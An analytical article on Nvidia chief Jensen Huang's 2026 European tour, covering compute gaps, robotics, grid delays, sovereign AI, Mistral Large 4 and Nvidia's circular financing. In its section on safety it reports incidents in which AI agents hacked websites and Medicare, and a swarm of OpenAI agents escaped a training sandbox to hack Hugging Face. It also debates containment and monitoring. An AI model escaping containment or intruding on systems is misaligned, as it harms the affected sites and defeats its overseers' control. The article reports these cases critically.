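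If the figures do come from there, they were 19 months old when Huang spoke in Berlin, a long time in this industry. Pilz and colleagues also estimated that their database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, because many companies keep their data centres secret. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if they were wrong by a lot.

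The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. To raise Europe's share of compute from 5 to 15 per cent, Europeans would need more than three times their present capacity, even if nobody else built anything. The $10 billion that Nvidia says it has invested would pay for little of this. Nvidia's British data centre plan implies a cost of $125,000 per GPU. At that rate, $10 billion would pay for 80,000 GPUs if Nvidia had spent all of it on data centres, while the British plan alone is for up to 120,000.

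Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, the president of General Catalyst, told ABC News before the keynote that "the big bottleneck is compute". Her firm invests in AI companies, so she has probably heard this complaint often, and she also has an interest in cheaper computing. The shortage is somewhat less severe than the share of machines located in Europe suggests, because European developers can rent GPUs in the United States if they can pay and their customers don't mind where their data goes.

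### What it costs to be behind

"Tell Europe: AI creates jobs," Huang said at a press conference in Berlin on 22 October, as AFP reported in Noovo Info's *Dangers de l'IA* (2026). He also said that every company would become an AI company. If so, a European manufacturer that adopts AI several years after its competitors could lose customers to them, and its workers could lose their jobs. But companies also adopt AI to do the same work with fewer people, so adopting it early can eliminate jobs too.

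The danger is much less clear for a country that merely fails to build the best models. An airline doesn't need to build its own aircraft, and an engineering firm in Stuttgart can use a model from California as easily as one from Paris. Europe would suffer if the foreign developer raised its prices or withdrew the service, but that risk comes from dependence more than from slow development.

In Paris, Huang presented open models as cheaper and more adaptable, and as the way for Europe to close the gap. A company that downloads an open-weight model avoids the enormous cost of training one and can fine-tune it on its own data with a few GPUs. This could speed up the use of AI in Europe a good deal, but it gives Europe no lead, because American and Chinese companies can download the same model.

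Open weights are also of limited help to a developer trying to build the world's best model. It can study and adapt what others have published, but to get ahead of them it still needs its own researchers, data and large training runs. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs, but it is less clear that anyone could overtake the American developers with so few.

### Whether Europe is suited to robotics

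In Berlin, Huang said that AI was moving from language models to "physical AI", which controls machines, and that European industry was well placed for the change. "That knowledge belongs to you," he told Merz, according to EconoTimes' *Merz Seeks Annual AI Talks With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, which relied on Nvidia's account of their conversation. He said AI could only augment that knowledge.

The argument has some merit. Robot developers are short of training data, and a carmaker or machine builder can record thousands of real tasks in its own factories, as Agile Robots does. Manufacturers' engineers also know which tasks are worth automating and how much a mistake costs. A software company in San Francisco would have to get that experience from others. Germany has nearly one and a half times as many industrial robots per worker as the United States.

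China is a much stronger competitor. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, of which 295,000 went to China and 85,000 to Europe. If working factories are the advantage, China is gaining it faster than Europe. The number of robots is an imperfect guide, though, because a conventional robot that repeats one programmed weld produces little data that a model could learn from.

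Foreign companies have also bought some of Europe's best-known robot makers. KUKA, in the Bavarian city of Augsburg, belongs to the Chinese appliance maker Midea, and in October 2025 the Swiss-Swedish company ABB agreed to sell its robotics business to Japan's SoftBank. The engineers may well stay in Europe, but the profits and main decisions might not.

Near the end of the Berlin keynote, Huang called four Microducks, small robots made by the French company Pollen Robotics, onto the stage. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林演讲风波* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Business Insider's report, describes what followed. When Huang told the robots to sleep, one kept walking for a while before lying down. He asked for somersaults, and apparently only two managed one. Another fell behind, tripped and got up by itself while Huang called "Focus!" Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges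 in Europe*, saw limits in motion control, understanding instructions and carrying them out steadily.

The audience laughed when a small robot fell over on stage. The fall is weak evidence about industrial arms bolted to the floor, but a factory needs a robot to perform a task correctly many thousands of times in a row, which is much harder than doing it once in a demonstration. European manufacturers' experience with reliability might matter more in factories than a slightly better AI model.

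The German government seems to accept the robotics argument. *Bericht* (2026), published on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten.de, reported that the government planned a partnership with Nvidia and wanted to invest a sum in the hundreds of millions to bring AI into industry. Two ministries signed a declaration of intent on 19 October, but it does not show that the government has committed any of this public money.

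### Electricity, money and regulation

Huang proposed addressing the shortage of data centres with Nvidia's new modular computing unit, which comes in a box like a shipping container. He said it would cut the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days, ABC News reported. In much of Europe, however, other steps take longer than installing the equipment.

A data centre with 50,000 GPUs needs about 100 megawatts, based on the estimate of 2 kilowatts per GPU used for the British pledge. If the grid operator's lines and transformers don't have that much spare capacity, it has to plan new ones, get permission and build them. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that a new data centre waits seven to ten years on average for a connection in Europe's established hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin). Saving six months on equipment would shorten an eight-year project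 by about 6 per cent, or not at all if the owner could have installed the equipment while waiting for the connection.

Grid delays are therefore a serious alternative to Huang's explanation, at least for the big cities. They can't be the full explanation, because American developers also wait years for connections in the busiest areas. Some have avoided the wait by burning gas on site to generate power, which costs more in Europe. The United States also has the largest cloud companies, which can pay for a data centre before they have customers for all of it. Huang acknowledged the funding problem when he told Europe to strengthen its venture capital market.

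Regulation matters too, but it takes several forms. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and it restricts some uses of AI. It doesn't cover planning permission or grid connections, so a company that wants to build a data centre near Frankfurt could be unaffected by the Act and still spend years dealing with planning law and grid rules. Huang would have a stronger case if he directed his complaint at those rules.

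On the energy question, Huang said on 22 October that AI should not be stifled, because it had a crucial role in financing future electricity generation. Big customers can make new power stations easier to finance, but new power stations do not help a data centre that is still waiting for a grid connection.

### What politicians said

Basu reports that Huang said, "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive," in his conversation with Merz on 19 October, and asked for patience with the words "Give Germany a chance. Give this industry a chance."

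This is reasonable as a warning against writing rules for companies that don't exist yet. Taken literally, it is wrong, because Europeans use American models, such as those behind ChatGPT, every day, and the AI Act applies to those models too.

Merz responded warmly. He proposed meeting Huang at least once a year to review Germany's progress in AI, and said he wanted Huang to see the country as a place to invest. At the same summit, Huang warned Germany against giving away knowledge and value to other countries, according to a dpa report in Schwarzwälder Bote's *Wirtschaftspolitik*. Huang resigned on 12 November, so any annual meeting with Merz will now be with someone else. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, is in charge while the board looks for a permanent successor.

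In France, President Macron welcomed Huang, and the economy minister compared the AI revolution to the Gold Rush. Merchants who sold tools to the miners often did better than the miners, so the comparison suggests that Nvidia, which sells the chips used for AI, may gain more than its European customers.

Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, came closest to Huang's position. "If we overregulate AI, it's not going to happen here," she said in Stockholm, according to DIGITIMES. But she also said she wanted Sweden to lead in finding an "innovative regulatory framework" that would make AI serve broader aims.

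These politicians all govern single countries that compete for the same data centres and startups, so they had little reason to argue with Huang when he was offering investment. The EU's legislators took a different view when they passed the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Since then the EU has moved some way towards Huang's position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

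### Calls to slow down, and Huang's reply

Dina noted that Huang arrived in Europe as calls there to slow AI development were growing. People who make such calls argue that because developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, they can't fully predict what it will do and need time to test it. In a race, a company that stops to test falls behind one that doesn't, and a new competitor makes it even harder for anyone to stop. On this view, Europe would make things worse by joining.

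In October 2025 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the British actor and writer Stephen Fry signed a public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until the public supported development and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

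That objection applies mainly to the race for the most capable models. A factory that fine-tunes an existing model to guide a welding robot adds very little to that race, so a European could consistently agree with Huang about robots and with Robinson about superintelligence.

In Berlin, Huang dismissed claims that AI would end human civilisation as "made up" and "cheap", according to Digital Journal's *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026). He told Fortune that AI was "completely in our control" and that people who believed otherwise "really ought to stop working on it". This ignores the reason some of them give for continuing, that less careful competitors would take the lead if they stopped. Huang used a similar argument when he told Europe that it could not risk staying out.

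In August, Huang said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Weeks later, he told the American broadcaster CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. In Berlin, he again accepted that there were reasons to stop, saying that anyone who knew they were causing harm should stop at once.

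In Stockholm, Huang said that nobody could hope, dream, regulate or advocate their way to AI safety, and that somebody had to create the technology, Dagens PS reported. He added that the methods for containing agents were well known and available, so no Swedish company should ever appear in a newspaper because of an agent incident. He told Fortune that websites on the early internet could infect a computer with a virus as soon as somebody clicked on them. Browsers solved this by running each site in isolation from the rest of the computer. He said agents should likewise run in a sealed container, or sandbox, and reach only what their owners allow.

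The incidents of 2026 are a problem for this view. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had intruded on dozens of websites, according to AFP, and an agent had hacked Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In the best-known case, as Nolan describes it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from the sandbox where the company was training them and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

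Huang told Fortune that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented all of these incidents. He may be right, since nearly any break-in looks preventable afterwards. But OpenAI has some of the best engineers in the industry, and its agents were already in a sandbox. Either the company carelessly failed to use well-known methods, in which case there is a case for making containment compulsory, or those methods were not good enough and Huang's assurance is premature.

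He also said in Stockholm that developers should simply not release an unsafe model. That would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during training.

The browser comparison also has limits. Isolation made the web much safer, but researchers still find ways out of browser sandboxes. Websites also need very little access, while an agent may need to read files, send messages and spend money. Even if its owner blocks everything else, the agent can still harm them by misusing those permissions.

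Engineering and regulation are also compatible. Engineers invented the seat belt, and governments then required carmakers to fit it. Huang had a commercial interest in the matter too, because Nvidia's OpenShell is containment software of this kind. It is open-source, but AFP reported that Nvidia, which opposes strict regulation, was recommending that customers buy its new system for confining misbehaving agents.

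Huang told Fortune that he was not willing to accept any cybersecurity incidents. Earlier in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the world might have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks, in return for much greater benefits.

### The protest at the Berlin keynote

About 20 minutes into Huang's speech on 21 October, activists from Greenpeace Germany projected the slogan "NVIDIA, clean up your dirty business" across the stage and held up a banner with the same words. One of them shouted a question about Nvidia technology in Russian weapons.

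Their demands were mainly about energy and the environment, and had little to do with the risk of AI escaping human control. In its press release, Greenpeace called on Nvidia to invest substantially in new renewable energy and to extend its target of 100 per cent renewable power to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030. Nvidia's target covers its own operations, but other companies make its chips, mostly in East Asia, where power grids still rely heavily on fossil fuels. Benjamin Stephan, a campaigner at Greenpeace International, also blamed the spread of data centres for higher electricity bills and damage to water supplies. He wanted "strong, binding regulation", roughly the opposite of what Huang had asked Merz for two days earlier.

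Greenpeace also demanded an independent audit of all distributors of Nvidia's products, to keep the products out of military equipment and prevent their use in human rights abuses. The question about Russia apparently referred to an August statement by Ukraine's military intelligence service, which said it had found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, in a Russian S-71 cruise missile. According to 凤凰网, the Ukrainians did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly supplying it. Small computers like this pass through many resellers, so Nvidia may not know who ends up using them, a gap that an audit of distributors would address.

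Huang promised to talk to the protesters later and asked the security guards not to be rough with them. "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang*). He then went back to his plans for European data centres.

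## Sovereign AI and dependence on Nvidia

Huang presented his European data centres, which would run on American chips, as a way for Europe to become more independent. Sovereign AI is meant to give a country control over the infrastructure, data and models behind its AI, but Basu thinks countries pursuing it may end up relying more than ever on one American company. Huang and Basu could both be right, because a country can control some parts of an AI system and depend on a foreign supplier for others.

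### The layers of an AI system

An AI service needs at least six things, and controlling each one means something different.

| Layer | What control means | Who has it in Europe now |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Being able to make the GPUs, or to buy equivalent ones elsewhere | Mostly Nvidia |
| Data centre | Owning the machines and deciding who uses them | Some European operators, but mainly American cloud companies |
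| Electricity | Having enough power and a grid connection | European utilities and grid operators |
| Model | Holding the weights, with the right to change them | Mistral and anyone who runs an open-weight model; American developers for closed ones |
| Data | Deciding who may see and copy it | European companies and public bodies, until they send it to a foreign service |
| Law | Having an operator that answers only to courts at home | Customers of European operators |

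Europe is weakest in chips. Nvidia designs its GPUs in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to do so, which gives the Netherlands some bargaining power, but no European company makes a comparable GPU. The factory that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make less advanced chips.

Most companies rent computing from a cloud provider and never buy a GPU. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market and European providers about 15 per cent. An ordinary European business therefore depends more immediately on these three companies than on Nvidia. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), the scholar Cecilia Rikap argues that excitement about AI agents and loud founders such as Elon Musk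 distracts people from the three companies' power.

The operator's nationality matters even when the data centre is in Europe. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require a US provider to hand over data it controls in any country. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, an executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never be handed over without the French authorities' agreement.

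European companies have a lot of useful data. At the Berlin investment summit, Merz asked the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized firms, to "open your doors for AI to make use of your data" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*). Whether these firms then keep control of their data depends on who runs the model and the machines.

A company can also own a layer without being able to replace it. At GTC, Polarise (2026), a German operator with data centres in Munich and Norway, launched a cloud service that covers everything from the building and "NVIDIA accelerated computing" to an office chatbot. It said that a European entity would eventually own and operate each layer. Polarise would then decide who uses its GPUs, but would have little say over the price of new ones or whether anyone would sell them to it.

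### Huang's case for open-weight models

Huang called open models cheaper and said in Paris that countries can customise them for their languages and their own sovereignty, Dina reported. In Nvidia's written pitch, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, Briski (2026) writes that organisations can customise the models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control.

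The argument about language is strongest for small markets. The developer of a closed model decides which languages to improve, and has little commercial reason to spend much on Maltese. A university in Malta with access to a model's weights could fine-tune it on Maltese text. The benefit is smaller for the larger European languages, which the leading closed models already handle well. But a court or an engineering firm might still want a model trained on its own terminology.

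Whether an open model is cheaper than a closed one depends on how much the customer uses it. Mistral's Large 4, for example, has a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits and runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 GPUs, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the five-year rental prices used earlier to value the British compute pledge, four GPUs cost about $78,000 to $150,000 a year. The customer pays this even when the GPUs are idle, while customers of a closed model usually pay only for the text they process. A ministry with thousands of users could well save money with an open model, but a firm with 20 employees probably couldn't.

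Huang's case is most convincing on data. Dotson (2026) explains in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* that a company with the weights can run the model on its own hardware, behind its own firewall, without exposing sensitive data to outside parties. If a hospital does this, the model's developer never receives the patients' records and so can't lose them or hand them to a foreign court, no matter who made the GPUs.

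Open weights also protect users from losing the model. Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* links the release to American restrictions on access to services such as Anthropic's, and quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, as saying that nobody can cut off access to weights once they are public. A government could still ban new downloads or stop the developer from publishing the next version, but it could hardly delete the copies people already have.

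### Mistral Large 4, layer by layer

Dina calls Mistral "the test" of the sovereignty pitch. The company previewed Large 4 on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. The model is a mixture of experts, with many specialised parts, and uses only a few for each piece of text. About 52 billion of its trillion weights are active at a time. This greatly reduces calculation but not memory use, so even the compressed version needs several GPUs.

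Large 4 fails on chips because Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs (Dina's account rounds this to 4,000). At the $30,000 per GPU assumed earlier, they would have cost about $114 million. Mistral's compressed version also uses NVFP4, a number format that Nvidia designed for its Blackwell generation (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). Mistral published the full weights too, so somebody else could make a compressed version for another manufacturer's chips.

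The data centre and electricity layers both pass. Mistral trained the model in its own European data centres and served the preview from them. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, 3,800 GPUs draw about 7.6 megawatts, which is modest for a modern data centre.

The model also passes, with a condition in its licence. Mistral released the previous model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows nearly any commercial use, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Large 4 has an adapted version of the MIT licence, another permissive licence, which lets anyone use the model free of charge unless they sell it to others as a hosted service. A hospital can therefore run and modify it freely, but a cloud company such as Polarise, which sells access to open-weight models, would presumably need an agreement with Mistral first.

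Customers who run Large 4 themselves keep their data, but they have a harder time finding out what Mistral trained the model on. Mistral says the training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official EU language, but it had not yet published its detailed technical report when it released the weights.

Customers who don't want to run the model themselves can use a European service that Mistral operates end to end under European law. Nvidia's minority stake in Mistral does not make the French company an American provider.

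Large 4 thus passes on every layer except chips. A European company using a closed American model on an American cloud would do considerably worse. But Large 4 isn't the best model available. In blind comparisons published by Mistral, graders preferred the code of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 in 78 per cent of cases.

The comparison with Chinese open-weight models is closer. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that write and run code, against 40 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. But Mistral's own chart shows two Chinese models ahead on a broader index of cybersecurity skills, and Cornelißen places Large 4 behind the best Chinese open models overall. A European organisation that only wanted control of its data and weights could choose a Chinese open model instead.

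For some work, control matters more than the average score. Mistral points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one test of finding and repairing software flaws because they refuse to do it. A bank's security team might need this kind of help during an attack. With its own copy of Large 4, the team could decide which requests to allow. An attacker with a copy could do the same, although Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests as long as its safeguards are in place.

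### How hard it would be to leave Nvidia

The objection to Huang's pitch is that Europeans who use free model weights still pay Nvidia for the hardware. His defenders can reply that Europeans who own their machines protect their data now and can switch to another supplier later. The hospital example shows that owning the machines does protect data. Whether Europeans could switch later depends on how easily their developers could move their software, what other hardware they could buy, and whether the US government would let them buy it.

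Nvidia's software, CUDA, is the main obstacle to switching to other companies' chips. Developers have written programs for it for nearly 20 years, and those programs don't run directly on other chips. Most AI developers now work in PyTorch, a free framework that translates their instructions for the chip underneath. PyTorch also supports AMD's GPUs, so an ordinary PyTorch program may need few changes to run on them. Kernels, the small programs that each carry out a single operation as fast as possible, are harder to move. AMD offers a tool that converts CUDA code automatically, but an engineer usually has to retune the result to get the speed back.

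Switching from Nvidia is easier for running a finished model than for training one. In 2024 AMD said that Meta was using only AMD's GPUs to serve its largest model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks without a failure that ruins the run. But Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from both Google and Amazon. Both companies have many engineers, and Anthropic works closely with the designers of its chips. A European hospital that only runs Large 4 could probably switch in weeks or months, while Mistral might need a year to move its training.

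Europe also has alternatives to Nvidia hardware. LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Finland, has about 12,000 AMD GPUs, and researchers used it to train Poro, a Finnish and English model with 34 billion weights. In November 2025 AMD announced that its GPUs would also power Alice Recoque, a large EuroHPC machine in France. Customers can also rent Google's TPUs in European data centres, though they would then depend on an American cloud company again.

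European chips are much further behind. The Dutch company Axelera AI makes processors for running models rather than training the largest ones, and France's SiPearl has concentrated on general-purpose processors. Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore, a British company that once hoped to compete with Nvidia, in 2024.

Switching to AMD would help Europeans negotiate a better price, but AMD and Google, like Nvidia, are American companies subject to US export rules. Switching to either would therefore offer little protection if the US government restricted sales.

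In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into groups and limited how many advanced AI chips some of them could buy. It set national limits for 17 EU countries, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, but not for the other ten, which included France, Germany and Sweden. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

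A cut-off looks unlikely at present because President Trump ordered officials in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. But the two policies came six months apart, so US policy could change again well within the lifetime of a data centre.

Losing access to American suppliers would hurt a company that owns its GPUs more slowly than one that uses only a closed American model, which could lose its service the same day. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switch, so Mistral's 3,800 GPUs would keep working if sales stopped. Mistral would lose access to replacements, new generations and perhaps software updates, and its machines would be badly out of date after about five years. Owning the machines therefore offers fairly good protection for data and in emergencies, but does little for long-term independence.

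### What Nvidia offered in Berlin

Nvidia's main new product at GTC was a modular data centre called the DSX POD (NVIDIA, 2026), which the Associated Press misnamed the "DSK Pod". It contains networking, cooling and electrical equipment and seven cabinets, each with 72 GPUs from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). Mistral would have needed about eight of these 504-GPU pods to match the number of GPUs it used for Large 4.

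Normally, technicians install and test the cabinets, pipes and cables at the site. With the pod, they do most of this in a factory while builders prepare the foundations and power supply, and a lorry then delivers the tested container. Nvidia says this shortens installation from about six months to two weeks, but only on a site that is ready. The pod is therefore most useful where there is already a grid connection. Polarise converts buildings that have one, using its own small modular data centres, and says it took its Munich site from concept to operation in six months.

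Nvidia supplies the reference design for the pods, and partners manufacture, adapt, install and maintain the containers, so some of the work could go to European companies. LeMagIT's *DSX Pod* (2026) reports that manufacturers and equipment makers had already signed up. But Nvidia's design covers the power, liquid cooling, cabling and mechanical structure as well as the GPUs. Nvidia used to sell chips and circuit boards, then whole cabinets and supercomputers, and the pod extends its specifications to much of the data centre. An owner who later wants AMD's cabinets might have to replace more than the GPUs.

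Nvidia also offered governments a package that Basu describes as a "full-stack" combination of Nvidia's chips and a new family of its open-weight models. Nvidia's open models now include Nemotron for language, Cosmos for robots and others for biology, driving and quantum computing. A government that buys the package gets its chips and models from the same American supplier.

| Layer | Mistral Large 4 | A European operator with a DSX POD and Nvidia's models |
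|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Data centre | Mistral owns it | The operator owns it, Nvidia designs it |
| Electricity | European suppliers | European suppliers |
| Model | Mistral develops it, users can adapt it | Nvidia develops it, the operator can adapt it |
| Data | The user keeps it | The operator keeps it |
| Law | European | European |

Depending on Nvidia for models is less serious than depending on it for chips, because a government could keep using the existing Nemotron weights if Nvidia stopped publishing new versions. It could also replace them with Large 4. But a government that stayed with Nemotron would rely on Nvidia for improvements, and Nvidia decides what the next model will be good at.

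Mistral and Nvidia are also connected in this layer. Briski lists Mistral, Black Forest Labs and the French company H as European partners in the Nemotron Coalition, which contributes data, research and expertise to Nvidia's models. Some European knowledge therefore goes into American models that Nvidia offers to Europe. Anyone can download these models, but the coalition could also help Nvidia compete with Mistral for government customers.

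Nvidia also announced a reference architecture for OpenShell, its software for containing agents. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) describes it as combining security software with Nvidia's GPUs, CPUs and data-processing chips. Operators can change OpenShell's code, but those that follow the whole architecture would also depend on Nvidia's hardware to control their agents. This adds to the British worry about safety tests built around Nvidia's tools.

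The analyst Jason Tsai (2026) reported in *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction* that Nvidia's message in Berlin was that Europe must produce AI as well as consume it. A German company that ran Nemotron in a pod would count as a producer in this sense, even though an American company had designed the model and most of the equipment. Nvidia's pitch also changes with the audience. By the start of December, it was promoting new open models as a way "to advance U.S. technology leadership".

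### Alibaba's version of the pitch

Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, made a very similar case on 7 October, six days before Huang spoke in Paris. He told founders and investors in Turin that for European sovereignty "the open source approach is the only way to go" (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*). He wanted Europeans to train open models on European data and run them on European infrastructure. Like Huang, he thought Europe's advantage was its industrial data.

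Tsai was more direct than Huang about the danger of relying on foreign suppliers. He said no country wants to depend entirely on another's technology, because a change of government could lead the supplier to cut it off. IT之家's *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that he was optimistic about Europe's neoclouds and criticised closed American laboratories for no longer publishing their research.

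His warning applies to Chinese suppliers too, and Tsai also has a commercial interest. Alibaba has narrowed its business to online shopping and "full-stack" AI, from computing infrastructure to applications, and spends about $25 billion a year from the shopping business on AI. Two weeks before the speech, Euronews' *Alibaba to open new cloud regions in Finland, Netherlands and Turkey* (2026) reported Alibaba's expansion in and around Europe.

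How much control Europeans would give up to Alibaba depends on which of its products they used. A company that downloaded one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and ran it itself would depend on Alibaba only for future versions. A company that rented computing in Alibaba's Finnish data centres would rely on a Chinese operator that is subject to both Chinese and European law. For computing, Nvidia's pod is clearly better for sovereignty because the European buyer operates it.

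Chinese chips are a less practical alternative. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, even outside the United States. Buying them therefore might not free a European operator from American rules.

### What European policymakers propose instead

European officials haven't ruled out Chinese models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Such testing is a sensible precaution with any downloaded model, because running it locally keeps the data private but doesn't make its answers accurate or the code it writes safe.

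The Commission mainly proposes more publicly supported compute. In April 2025 it set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. It also planned up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and wanted to raise €20 billion of public and private money for them. Each gigafactory would have about 26 times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4.

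Vittorio Colao, a former Vodafone chief executive and former Italian digital minister, also wants more European compute. He told reporters in Turin that he wants this alongside simpler rules for startups and a single European capital market (Constantin, 2026, *Vittorio Colao*). A single capital market could help European operators finance their own machines and rely less on investors such as Nvidia.

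Rikap is more sceptical of the official approach. According to the introduction to her interview with Green European Journal, the EU has mostly tried to restrain the technology giants through regulation, which has fallen short, and the newer push for sovereignty can succeed only if it starts with democratic choice and a shared idea of what the technology is for. Building a gigafactory does not obviously meet that condition, since its owners could use it for whatever work pays best.

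The gigafactories also do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American chips. By June 2025, 76 groups had expressed interest in building one, and by the Commission's count they planned to acquire at least three million GPUs. Most of those would almost certainly have to come from American companies. That August, the EU said in a joint trade statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, four times what Nvidia says it has invested in Europe.

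The EU funds alternatives. Its DARE project, which began in 2025 and includes Axelera AI, is developing European processors. The budget for its first phase is €240 million, less than 1 per cent of the planned purchases from the United States. Other programmes also support chipmaking.

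## Whether the money returns to Nvidia as chip sales

In circular financing, a supplier funds companies that then buy its products, so some of its sales revenue is its own money coming back. Nvidia's European stakes could work this way. Basu recounts that Huang announced the British ones by shouting "I am giving you money!" from the stage in London. The owners of Europe's planned gigafactories, by contrast, would buy their chips with public money or money from their own investors.

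### How it differs from venture capital and from a loan

Unlike a venture capital fund, a supplier that buys a startup's shares also profits when the startup orders its products. A supplier can instead lend customers the money to buy its products, which is called vendor financing. Around 2000, the American telephone equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to new telephone companies, and when some of them went bankrupt, it lost both the loans and the customers. An equity investment is safer for the customer, which never has to repay it, but riskier for the supplier, because a bankrupt company's lenders are paid before its shareholders.

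A guarantee costs the supplier nothing at first. The supplier promises to cover some of the lender's loss if the customer doesn't pay. GPU makers often guarantee the future value of GPUs used as security for loans, according to the US Federal Reserve's latest report on financial stability, as summarised in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Suppose a lender accepts a $30,000 GPU as security and the maker guarantees a value of $10,000 after four years. If the GPU sells for $4,000 at that point, the maker owes the lender $6,000.

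The Federal Reserve used the term "circular financing" for this kind of debt combined with equity stakes. It warned that the guarantors may lose much more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

### Why investors worry

When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, it exchanges cash for another asset, so the purchase doesn't reduce its reported profit. If the customer then spends the cash on Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia records the sale as revenue. Its profit can therefore rise on a sale that it financed itself. Anyone looking only at revenue could easily overestimate how much of their own money customers have for GPUs. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) makes this point about AI companies generally, warning that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

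The supplier also loses twice if a customer it has funded fails, because its shares in the customer become worthless and the orders stop. James Kisner of Water Tower Research called Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). If Nvidia has guaranteed the customer's debts, it loses that money too. The guarantee on used GPUs is especially risky, since their price would fall furthest if many customers failed at once and had to sell.

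The sales are real, however, because Nvidia delivers working GPUs that people use. While chips are scarce, funding a customer may not increase Nvidia's total sales, because somebody else would have bought the same GPUs. In November 2026, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia's suppliers were "working feverishly to build more", which suggests that the company could still sell nearly everything it made. Circular financing would distort its sales more once supply caught up with demand.

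Nvidia is also counting on continued demand. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If its customers ran out of money, Nvidia could be left with parts it had already agreed to buy.

### An illustration with $100 million

In a hypothetical deal with invented proportions, Nvidia buys $100 million of new shares in an AI model developer. The developer spends 60 per cent on compute and the rest on salaries and other costs. It rents the compute from cloud providers, which also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff. Half of the $60 million spent on compute eventually reaches Nvidia as $30 million in revenue from hardware sales.

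Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At that rate, it spends $7.6 million of the $30 million making the hardware and keeps about $22.4 million. It then has $77.6 million less cash than it started with, but owns shares that cost $100 million. Those shares could lose 22 per cent of their value before the arrangement lost money, leaving aside tax and Nvidia's other expenses.

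The general calculation is:

hardware sales = money available × fraction spent on compute × fraction of that reaching Nvidia

For a neocloud, all three can be larger. It spends most of its money on data centres and buys the GPUs directly. It also borrows, so it can spend several times what Nvidia put in. A software company such as Doctolib spends mainly on staff and rents its computing, much of which may run on ordinary processors.

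| What Nvidia funds with $100 million | Money available | Spent on compute | Of that, reaching Nvidia | Nvidia's sales | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $100 million | 60% | 50% | $30 million | $22.4 million |
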